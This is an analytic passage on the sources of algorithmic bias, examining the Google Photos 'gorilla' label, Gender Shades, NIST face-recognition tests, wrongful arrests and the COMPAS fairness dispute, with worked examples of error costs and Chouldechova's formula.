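Suresh and Guttag thought the remark was so controversial because it treated data as fixed and separate from the people and decisions that produced it. They also argued that not every problem comes from the data. Their 2019 framework listed six sources of harm, and the 2021 version added a seventh, "learning bias", for design choices that widen performance gaps between examples. The last two columns below apply the formula and the perfect-score test to their list.

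| Source of harm | Example | Where it enters | Does a perfect score remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Word vectors that link nurses with women | An unequal world, accurately recorded | No |
| Representation bias | ImageNet, a photo collection with about 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China | Which examples are in the sum | Yes |
| Measurement bias | Arrests in place of crimes | The labels, and sometimes the inputs | Not if the label is wrong |
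| Aggregation bias | One model of diabetes complications for all ethnic groups | The rules that training can choose from | Yes |
| Learning bias | Compressing a model, which preserves the commonest features at the expense of rare ones | Weights, error costs and other design choices | Yes |
| Evaluation bias | A benchmark with few dark-skinned women | Outside the sum, in the testing | Yes |
| Deployment bias | Crime predictions that influence the length of a sentence | Outside the sum, in the use | No |

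Sara Hooker argues against LeCun's view at greater length in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She describes the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset as a "surprisingly sticky belief". She argues that a developer's choices, including the loss function and the structure of the network, "express a preference for final model behavior". The example of the 900 and 100 supports her argument, because changing a weight from one to nine changed who suffered the errors without changing any records.

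Hooker also makes a practical argument that better design may be less work than comprehensive data collection. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises two conditions that she thinks a repair to the data must meet: developers have to know in advance which characteristics are connected with the harm, and they need complete and reliable records of those characteristics. The engineer in Christian's book whose company hid such information from him couldn't have met the second condition. Some repairs to the objective have the same weakness, since counting each error in group B nine times requires knowing who is in B.

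Stinson gives an example of an objective that causes harm without any fault in the data. The k-means algorithm sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by placing a centre in each, so that the total distance from points to their nearest centres is as small as possible. The same method could site two clinics along a road with 450 people at kilometre 0, 450 at kilometre 10 and 10 at kilometre 30. With clinics at 0 and 10, only the last ten people have to travel, and the total is 10 × 20 = 200 kilometres. A clinic at 30 would save them the journey, but the other 900 people would then share one clinic and travel 4,500 kilometres in total. The objective therefore leaves the ten people 20 kilometres from a clinic, although everyone is in the data and every address is correct. Minimising the average journey of whichever group travels further, the 900 or the ten, would put a clinic near the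 ten, since the 900 would then average only 5 kilometres.

Stinson also describes a fault in the range of rules available to the model. In 2020 the UK cancelled its school-leaving exams because of COVID-19 and used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had given. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one for anybody there. Stinson points out that the data included every school's exam history, so missing records did not cause the problem. Giving more weight to gifted pupils at weak schools would not have helped either, because the model could not give them the grade they deserved.

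Data still matters, because even a program with a well-chosen objective cannot learn what heart attacks look like in women if its records contain almost none. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* finds strong moral arguments for large, diverse and representative datasets, but adds that nobody has worked out how to collect them in practice.

Biased data don't always bias a model in the expected direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes conditions under which the bias reverses. For example, a lender prejudiced against group B might lend to its members only if they impress him in an interview whose results aren't recorded. The few who get loans will be unusually reliable, so a program that learns from repayments may rate B too favourably, and more so the more prejudiced the lender is. This requires rather special conditions, including outcomes recorded only for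 the people he accepted, but it shows that knowing the data are biased isn't enough to know whom the model will harm.

Passi and Barocas look at an earlier stage, when someone turns a vague aim into a quantity that a program can predict. An employer who wants "good" sales staff might prefer personable applicants but end up predicting sales figures because they are easier to measure. Another definition of "good" might serve the business just as well and exclude fewer people from a disadvantaged group. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data-science team and found that its members kept renegotiating how to define the problem, rarely with explicit thought about right and wrong. On this view, the people who choose what to predict have already settled much of both the data and the objective before anyone asks which is to blame.

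Recent researchers generally allow that bias can have more than one cause. *Prejudiced Futures?* (2025) follows the philosophers Fazelpour and Danks in tracing bias from problem specification through data collection to the criteria that training optimises. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes bias in data from bias in design and argues that they reinforce each other. Researchers still disagree about how to classify particular cases. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses "optimization bias" for badly chosen objectives and measures, and gives the example of a model that makes nurses female because its developers optimised it for coherence or realism. Suresh and Guttag classify much the same association as historical bias.

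According to an article in Tech Policy Press, such faults may have no location, and people who claim to locate a problem are really creating one. Its example is Amazon's recruitment tool, where the problem might be placed in the algorithm, the data, the position of women in the technology industry or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. This view is reasonable for the 900 and 100, where "too few examples" and "the wrong weights" describe the same fault, but it is less convincing for a wrong label. The medical researcher and her co-worker tried the same repair, which could have worked only for her, because his ratings would have misled the program however many he collected.

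## Google Photos and face analysis: missing data or wrongly priced errors

Christian and Russell both describe how Google's photo app labeled two black people as gorillas, but they blame different faults. Christian discusses it in his chapter on who appears in the training examples, whereas Russell thinks Google's software treated all mistakes as equally bad. Google has never published the app's training pictures or its loss function, so the evidence for either view is indirect. Researchers know more about commercial software that classifies gender or matches faces, because they could test it themselves.

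### The incident and the blocked label

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, which had just started sorting them by content. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but labelled a series of photos of Alciné and a friend at a concert "gorilla". Alciné knew the word's long history as an insult to black people, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter.

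Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, replied about two hours later, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. He asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account to find out how the error had happened. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* reproduces their exchange. Alciné reported two photos under the search terms "gorilla" and "gorillas", and Zunger later told him that the app should no longer group pictures under that label. WNYC reported that the whole repair took 14 hours.

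BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* also quotes Zunger promising longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Taking more care with certain words treats some mistakes as worse than others, as Russell would later recommend. Better recognition of dark-skinned faces is meant to reduce mistakes about a particular group, which is the remedy Christian's explanation suggests.

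Google's lasting fix was to stop using the label. Russell notes that by early 2018 the app would not classify even a very clear picture of a gorilla with two babies. In May 2023 the New York Times tested the app on 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app found the cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app had the same gap, and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

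Google has since changed the search. In September 2024 the search began to accept queries in everyday language, and Google gave some users in the United States early access to Ask Photos, a conversational search that runs on its Gemini models. Marzan (2025), in *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos*, announced that more people could use Ask Photos. Nobody seems to have published a gorilla test of the newer search, so the latest public test of the block dates from May 2023.

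### Christian's explanation: who is in the pictures

Christian's account begins with photographic film, long before Google. Fstoppers' *Google Says That It Is Improving How Its Phones Photograph Black Skin* describes the Shirley card, a reference picture from Kodak that photo labs used to calibrate colours. The woman on the card was usually white, and a lab that got her skin right could easily lose the detail in a darker face. Christian writes, in a passage SuperSummary quotes from page 27, that the lack of diversity in film and television is in many cases "inside the camera itself".

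The film story is closer to Russell's explanation than to the one Christian goes on to give, because Kodak had been treating mistakes about some subjects as less serious than mistakes about others. Missing data doesn't fully explain the problem, since Kodak could have photographed as many dark-skinned people as it liked. Lorna Roth, whose research Christian draws on, found that the company began to improve its rendering of browns after makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that their products photographed badly.

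That explanation is Hardt's argument about minorities (page 29). Suppose a network learns to tell people from apes using a million pictures of pale people and very few of dark-skinned people. Skin colour will separate nearly all of its examples correctly, so the network may rely on it, although the shape of the face would be a better guide. The network will still do very well on average, but nearly all its mistakes will be on pictures of dark-skinned people. With more of those pictures in its training data, it would learn not to rely on skin colour.

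Christian's later point about a biased world (pages 33 and 34) is harder to apply to Google Photos than to word2vec, because a set of accurately labelled photos would not include a person marked "gorilla". The people who labelled the photos might have used racist labels, but nobody has shown that they did.

Christian also quotes Alciné, who as a programmer was not inclined to blame the software. "It did exactly what it was designed to do," he says, a remark the Kirkus review highlights. That description would fit either a network with too few dark-skinned people in its training set or one trained to treat every mistake as equally bad.

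### Russell's explanation: what each mistake costs

Russell distinguishes two jobs that a trained network can do. It can report probabilities, for example that a dog is 70 per cent likely to be a Norfolk terrier and 30 per cent likely to be a Norwich terrier, and leave the rest of the system to act on them. In that role it only needs to be accurate. But labelling someone's photo in an app is an action with consequences, and unless every label is certain to be right, a designer has to specify how bad each possible mistake would be.

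Russell thinks it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed loss function that penalised every error equally (pages 59 and 60). Mistaking a person for a gorilla would then have carried the same penalty as mistaking one breed of terrier for another. He adds that this was clearly not the true loss function of Google or its users, given the public relations disaster that followed.

He does not explain how such networks are trained, but the usual method supports his point. For each picture, training typically applies a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network assigned to the right label. If it assigned 40 per cent to "person", the penalty is about 0.92, whether the other 60 per cent went to "gorilla" or to "statue", so nothing in training marks one mistake as worse than the other unless somebody adds a further penalty.

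The penalties matter most when the network's prediction is uncertain. Suppose it assigns a picture a 60 per cent chance of showing a gorilla and a 40 per cent chance of showing a person. The penalty is 1,000 for labelling a person a gorilla, 20 for labelling a gorilla a person, and 5 for leaving the picture unlabelled. These figures are invented, but most people would probably rank the penalties in the same order.

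| Choice | Expected cost | Expected cost if every error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label it "gorilla" | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 | 0.4 |
| Label it "person" | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.6 |
| Leave it unlabelled | 5 | Not available |

The app should leave the picture unlabeled. If it has to choose a label and all errors are weighted equally, it will choose "gorilla", because that label has the higher estimated probability.

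With these penalties, the app should use the gorilla label only if the chance that the picture shows a person is below 0.5 per cent, since 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. It should use "person" if that chance is above 75 per cent, and otherwise no label. A clear photo of a gorilla at the zoo could still get the gorilla label. Google's block is much cruder because it also hides pictures the app could label with near certainty.

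Specifying in advance how bad each error would be is a very large job, because 5,000 labels allow 5,000 × 4,999 possible confusions, or about 25 million. Russell therefore wants a system that explicitly represents its uncertainty about how bad each error is. It might query a designer about whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking a person for an animal, and it might leave some images unlabeled until it had more information.

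A system can avoid the gorilla label without any information about history, provided it allows even a small probability that the mistake is terrible. Suppose it assigns a 90 per cent probability to a loss of 10 for calling a person a gorilla, and a 10 per cent probability to a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from that mistake is 9 + 1,000 = 1,009. If the probability that the picture shows a person is 0.4, the gorilla label has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1,009, or about 404, and leaving the picture unlabelled is by far the best choice.

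Some of the other labelling failures of 2015 fit this explanation better than Christian's. WNYC mentions that Flickr, another photo service, had tagged concentration camps as "jungle gyms". Confusing two kinds of metal structure is an ordinary visual mistake, though this one was exceptionally harmful, and no group of people was obviously missing from the data.

### What the evidence supports

Google has apparently never published a technical account of the cause, and Russell writes that it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. PetaPixel reports that Google "claimed" to have used too few photos of black people, but that claim does not appear in any of Google's public statements from 2015. The New York Times article that PetaPixel was summarising attributed it to former employees who had worked on the technology.

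Zunger gave a different account in *Asking the Right Questions About AI*, a 2017 essay written after he left Google. He recalled that his colleagues first suspected a lack of black faces, but that the training data turned out to include people of all races. He cited no documents, and he had been responsible for defending the product publicly. His account is also compatible with Hardt's argument, since a dataset can include people of all races and still contain far fewer pictures of some than of others.

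Zunger had already said in 2015 that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). If that is right, the app often confused people with animals, and one of these errors happened to repeat an old racist insult. This would support Russell's case. But nobody has published how often the app made each mistake, and it could have misread black faces far more often than white ones.

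A later experiment suggests that skin colour did affect software of this kind. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril darkened the skin of cartoon characters without changing the rest of the picture. In most cases, this led Google Vision, an online labelling service, to label the character an animal. In an earlier test by the same organisation, AlgorithmWatch, Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but "tool" after the testers lightened the skin. The fact that some errors do more harm than others can't explain why changing only the skin colour would change the label. Both experiments used only a few images and neither tested Google Photos, so their results are only suggestive.

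After the thermometer test, Google restricted the "gun" label to cases where the software's confidence was high. That decision weighs the harm of a false label against that of a missed one, and is less drastic than removing the label. Kayser-Bril lists unbalanced data, racist tagging and a failure to optimise for fairness as possible causes, but concludes that nobody can identify the right one without an independent audit.

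The perfect-score test can't show which explanation is right either, because it can't detect badly chosen costs. The two explanations are also not fully independent, since Russell's rule relies on the network's probabilities, which may be wrong for people who are rare in the training data. Suppose the network is 99.9 per cent sure that a photo of a dark-skinned man shows a gorilla. The expected cost of the label is then 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, which is less than 5, so a system with sensible costs will still give him the offensive label.

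Better data could also have prevented the error. If more training pictures had raised the network's probability for "person" from 40 to 98 per cent, it would have labelled the photo correctly even with the same penalty for every error. But nobody could have been sure in advance of having enough pictures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told WNYC that a machine might need "thousands or millions of examples" to catch all the different types of error. Setting different penalties is useful for the errors that remain after training on better data.

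Google Photos is therefore weak evidence for either book's explanation. Russell's claim about weighting all errors equally and Christian's claim about missing data are plausible because they describe how people usually build classifiers and collect pictures. Both were probably true of the app, but that doesn't show that either was enough to cause the error.

### *Gender Shades*

The case for missing data is stronger for software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, mainly because of *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, IJB-A and Adience. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent and 7.4 per cent.

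They then built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist helped classify skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin responds to sunlight. The researchers counted types four to six as darker. In 2017 they ran the pictures through three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

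IBM's classifier misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, 12.0 per cent of darker-skinned men, 7.1 per cent of lighter-skinned women and 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate was about 12 per cent. On a benchmark with the same mix of people as IJB-A, the overall rate would have been 0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3, or about 5 per cent. A company could have tested its product on a respected benchmark, got a good result and never noticed that it misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

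In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the three products and added two from companies that *Gender Shades* hadn't named.

| Product | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
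| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is roughly what the missing-data explanation predicts. The task and the answers counted as correct stayed the same, but the errors fell sharply within about a year. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and benchmark datasets. Nobody had to work out what people wanted from a gender classifier, as they would have if the label had been wrong.

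The argument has some gaps. The two unbalanced collections were benchmarks, and the companies had not disclosed what they trained on, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not show directly that the training data caused the errors. Microsoft had also improved the classifier itself, and outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the new pictures. All five companies could have collected more photographs, but the three that *Gender Shades* had criticised were doing better than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't criticised. This suggests that public embarrassment mattered too.

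Face++ misclassified the gender of only 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men, slightly less than its error on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified a third of darker-skinned women, so a shortage of dark faces is also too simple an explanation. Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues, several of them at IBM, altered the skin tone in photographs for *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) and concluded that skin type was not driving the gap. Their evidence pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to classifiers that treated make-up as a sign of a woman. If they are right, a company needs pictures of many different-looking women, with and without make-up, and a quota for skin tone would leave part of the problem unsolved.

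### Face recognition in NIST's tests

For face recognition in the strict sense, the largest body of evidence comes from NIST. For its 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The rate of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In one-to-one matching, it was usually high for Asian people and for the two groups Romine mentioned to Congress, women and African Americans. The rate of failures to match two pictures of the same person varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

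Many algorithms from China had low false-match rates on East Asian faces, whereas most Western algorithms did not. This strongly suggests that training data matter, since the most likely reason for the difference is that Chinese developers trained on more Chinese faces. NIST could not confirm this because it did not have access to the training data. Pangelinan and colleagues compared several possible causes of unequal accuracy and found that imbalance in the training data mattered less directly than how much of the face was visible in the test pictures.

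NIST has continued the tests and publishes results for new algorithms by sex, age and region of birth. False match rates still differ between groups, but the size of the differences varies so much between products that a buyer can learn very little from an average. Some of the most accurate algorithms in the 2019 report also had some of the smallest differences, so a police force can't justify buying a poor one by saying that nothing better exists.

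These differences matter more when police search a large collection. Suppose an algorithm falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million in one group, and one in 100,000 in another. If police search 500,000 photographs of people from the suspect's group, and the suspect isn't among them, they will get an average of 0.5 false matches in the first group and 5 in the second. They could require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match, but they would then miss more real suspects. Somebody has to decide how many wrongly suspected people to accept for each additional lead, and the people who decide are seldom at risk of being wrongly suspected themselves. This is another case of Russell's question about how to weigh different errors.

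### Wrongful arrests and the choice to deploy

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, on suspicion of stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill described the case in the New York Times that June. The state police had run a blurred still from a shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driving-licence photo as a possible match. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen the theft only on the same video.

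A better-trained algorithm might not have suggested Williams, but it would still have been working from a blurred picture and would sometimes have returned a stranger who looked like the thief. More varied training data also couldn't have stopped the detectives from treating a lead as an identification, or from later treating the contractor's choice as independent evidence when it came from the same video.

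In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. According to her lawsuit, the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant, a difference an officer could have seen without software. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face-recognition match. The most direct remedy so far came in a 2024 settlement with Williams, in which Detroit agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result or a photo line-up that directly followed one.

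Christian's and Russell's explanations both concern how to improve a system's output, not whether anyone should use it. WNYC's presenter asked Bengio whether companies should deploy deep learning at all if it could make such offensive mistakes. He replied that this was "a choice that they have to make", and that there would be mistakes to deal with. Microsoft later made such a choice about gender classification. It had already cut its error on darker-skinned women from about 21 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a strong example of what better data can do. In 2022 it still announced that it would withdraw gender estimation from its public face-analysis service, along with estimates of age and emotion, because people could use such features to stereotype others or deny them services.

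## COMPAS: a proxy label and conflicting measures of fairness

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute accepted nearly the same figures but disagreed about whether the tool was fair. Microsoft, by contrast, could improve its gender classifier because it and its critics agreed on what counted as a mistake. The COMPAS figures also counted arrests, although the courts wanted to know about crimes. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on what fairness meant.

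### ProPublica's figures

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters compared the scores with what happened afterwards. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, they kept only the 11,757 people it had scored at that stage. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

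The reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found errors in just under 4 per cent. They counted someone as a recidivist, or repeat offender, if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing didn't count. They treated both medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in these than in low scores. The final sample had 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

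| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Higher scores followed by a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |
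| All predictions that were right | 2,359 of 3,696 = 64% | 1,644 of 2,454 = 67% |

The *false positive rate*, the share with higher scores among people whom police did not arrest again, was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The *false negative rate*, the share with low scores among people whom police did arrest again, was higher for white defendants. Counting only "high" scores as a prediction of arrest reduced the false positive rates to 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, but the rate for black defendants was then about three times as high.

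ProPublica also adjusted for sex, age, past crimes and whether police later arrested the person again. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

### Northpointe's reply and Christian's 61 per cent

Northpointe published a 37-page critique that relied on the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the comparison in the second-last row of the table. Black and white defendants with higher scores had roughly the same chance of a new arrest. The company described the unequal errors as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores happen to differ. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from three criminal-justice researchers, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

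That July, ProPublica replied that Northpointe's point was true but incomplete. Judges, the main customers, want a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score despite that. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

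On page 61, in a passage that SuperSummary reproduces, Christian writes that COMPAS was indeed calibrated (a given score meant the same observed risk in each group) and that it predicted with 61 per cent accuracy for black and white defendants alike. But the 39 per cent of mistakes, he writes, were of strikingly different kinds for the two groups. The dispute was therefore now about which statistical measure should define fairness.

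Christian's conclusion is right, but the 61 per cent he treats as the tool's accuracy is its positive predictive value for all defendants together, the share of people with higher scores whom police arrested again (2,035 of 3,317). COMPAS was right in about 65 per cent of all its predictions. The remaining 39 per cent in Christian's account consists entirely of people with higher scores and no new arrest, so it can't include the white defendants who got low scores and reoffended. He probably took the error from ProPublica, whose July reply refers to "the 40 percent of predictions that were incorrect". The confusion persists in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which compares the 61 per cent with Northpointe's claim of 68 per cent, a measure of how often the tool correctly ranks two defendants by risk.

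ProPublica also mixed up the measures elsewhere. Its reply says that 45 per cent of black defendants with higher scores were misclassified, but its own table gives 37 per cent, lower than the 41 per cent for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* likewise claims that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than black defendants, but the table gives 59 per cent and 63 per cent respectively. These mistakes don't undermine the finding of unequal false positive rates, but they make it harder for a reader to see that both sides' main figures can be correct at once.

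### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have removed the disparity by finding an error in its program. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that ties the measures together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

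The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N, Np people reoffend, and the tool flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who don't reoffend. Multiplying Np(1 − FNR) by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of people it flags wrongly. Dividing that by N(1 − p), the number who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In both groups the tool has a PPV of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent.

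| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 | 120 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same proportion of reoffenders in each. But people in group 1 who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group 2.

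The tool's designers could bring group 1's false positive rate down to 17 per cent and keep the PPV at 60 per cent, but the tool would then flag only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders, missing 74 per cent. Chouldechova did the same calculation for Broward County. For black defendants to have the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, their false negative rate would have to rise from 28 to around 70 per cent. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. A court would then flag white defendants at some scores that would not flag black defendants, and many people would call that discrimination too.

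Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with no cut-off between high and low, such as the one between 4 and 5. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for reoffenders in both groups.

An example shows why these requirements clash. Suppose 60 per cent of defendants with long criminal records reoffend, and 20 per cent of those with short records, whichever group they belong to. A tool gives each defendant the correct probability as a score. If 750 of the 1,000 people in group 1 have long records, but only 250 of the 1,000 in group 2, the base rates are again 50 and 30 per cent. The average score of people who don't reoffend is 44 per cent in group 1 and 26 per cent in group 2, even though the tool gives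 the same score to any two people with the same record.

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that a tool can meet all three requirements only if its predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. Perfect predictions leave no errors to distribute between groups. With equal base rates, the tool may have to be less informative to meet the requirements. In Chouldechova's formula, a PPV of 100 per cent makes the false positive rate zero in every group, and equal values of p, PPV and FNR make the false positive rates equal. A tool can nearly meet all three requirements only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on the scoring method, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

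Neither exception applied in Broward County, because COMPAS was wrong about a third of the time and the base rates in ProPublica's data were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. But those are rates of arrest, and the gap in reoffending could be smaller or larger.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Northpointe's documents are inconsistent about what the score predicts. In its guide for practitioners, which ProPublica quotes, the company says the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense". In a 2009 study of the tool's accuracy, the company used "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing" as the outcome. A judge who read only the guide might not realise that the company had checked the scores against arrests.

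Many crimes do not lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. Some people recorded as having no new arrest therefore probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders more often in one group than in the other, fairness tests that use these data may mislead.

Christian describes this gap on page 76 and says it should worry both conservatives and progressives, because the system may recommend release for people who resemble criminals who were never caught and detention for people who resemble those the police watched too closely.

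Arrest is thus a proxy label for crime, and that problem would remain even if a score predicted arrests perfectly, though the conflict over errors would disappear. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new crime. Police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and arrest 200 of its offenders, but only 100 of group B's. A perfect predictor of arrests flags exactly those people. It makes no mistakes when checked against the arrest records, so it passes both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. A judge who relies on it will still detain twice as many people from A as from B, although the two groups commit crimes at the same rate.

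In this example the base rates differ only because of the policing. If that were also true in Broward County, the label would partly cause the conflict between the measures, and accurate crime records would reduce it. The 12-point gap could also reflect real differences in offending, which may have causes such as poverty. ProPublica's data can't distinguish these possibilities, because they record only people the police caught.

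Policing can distort the inputs as well as the label. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a numerical example with ten yes-or-no risk factors, which could include a previous arrest. In both of its groups, 3 per cent of people go on to commit violence, and those people have the same risk factors in each group. Heavier policing of one group gives more of its non-violent members a record that looks risky. When the tool applies the same rule to both groups, more than half of the people it flags in the less-policed group turn out to be violent, compared with only 11 per cent in the other.

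Christian adds that such records can create a feedback loop in predictive policing, because arrest data determine where officers patrol and so whom they arrest next. COMPAS doesn't direct patrols, so this applies to it only indirectly.

Researchers still use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending because they have no better measure for a whole population of defendants. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), a re-analysis of the COMPAS data, accepts this proxy but calls the choice "itself debatable".

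### What more data or a corrected formula could change

"Unrepresentative data" does not describe this case well. Hardt's argument that minorities suffer because there is less data about them may apply to the records Northpointe used to build COMPAS, which outsiders haven't seen. But in Broward County black defendants were the larger group, and the disparity still appeared. Adding defendants to the data would not change how police made arrests, and Chouldechova's formula holds for any number of people.

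The case doesn't fit the model of a simple coding error either. When the Danish researchers' bicycle rode in circles, they all knew that something had gone wrong, and they could judge any correction by whether the bicycle reached its intended destination. Northpointe knew that the false positive rates were unequal and still thought the tool was working properly. If the county asked a programmer to repair it, the programmer would first have to ask which measure to equalise, and ProPublica and Northpointe would give different answers.

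People also disagree about how bad each mistake is, and arrest records can't resolve that disagreement. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging someone needlessly. About 31 in every 100 Broward defendants with low scores were arrested again. Flagging all 100 would therefore mean 69 needless flags. Flagging none would mean missing 31 reoffenders, which on the lowest estimate is as bad as about 81 needless flags (31 × 2.6). So on any of these estimates, the court should flag even the people whom COMPAS labels low risk. Someone who considers the two mistakes equally bad would flag none of them, since 31 is less than 69.

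Replacing arrests with a true record of crimes would fix the proxy label, but the disagreement about fairness would remain. If the groups' true base rates differed even slightly, an imperfect tool would still treat the groups unequally by some measure of fairness. A critic may reasonably call the objective misspecified, but has to say whose wishes it fails to meet.

### How COMPAS works and how well it predicts

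Christian's book is about machine learning, and COMPAS is an odd example of it. The statistics professor Tim Brennan and the prison manager Dave Wells founded Northpointe in 1989. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS dates from the 1990s and was developed from an existing risk assessment, the LSI-R. COMPAS has 137 questions, including how many of a defendant's friends take illegal drugs and whether his parents ever went to jail.

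Northpointe has disclosed that the violence score is a weighted sum, in which the program multiplies a defendant's age and other factors by fixed numbers and adds the results. It has not published how it chose the weights. Before the 2016 article, the company gave ProPublica the basics of its formula for predicting future crime, which included education and employment, but withheld the calculation. Outsiders therefore don't know what objective the developers used or how far they relied on machine learning in the modern sense.

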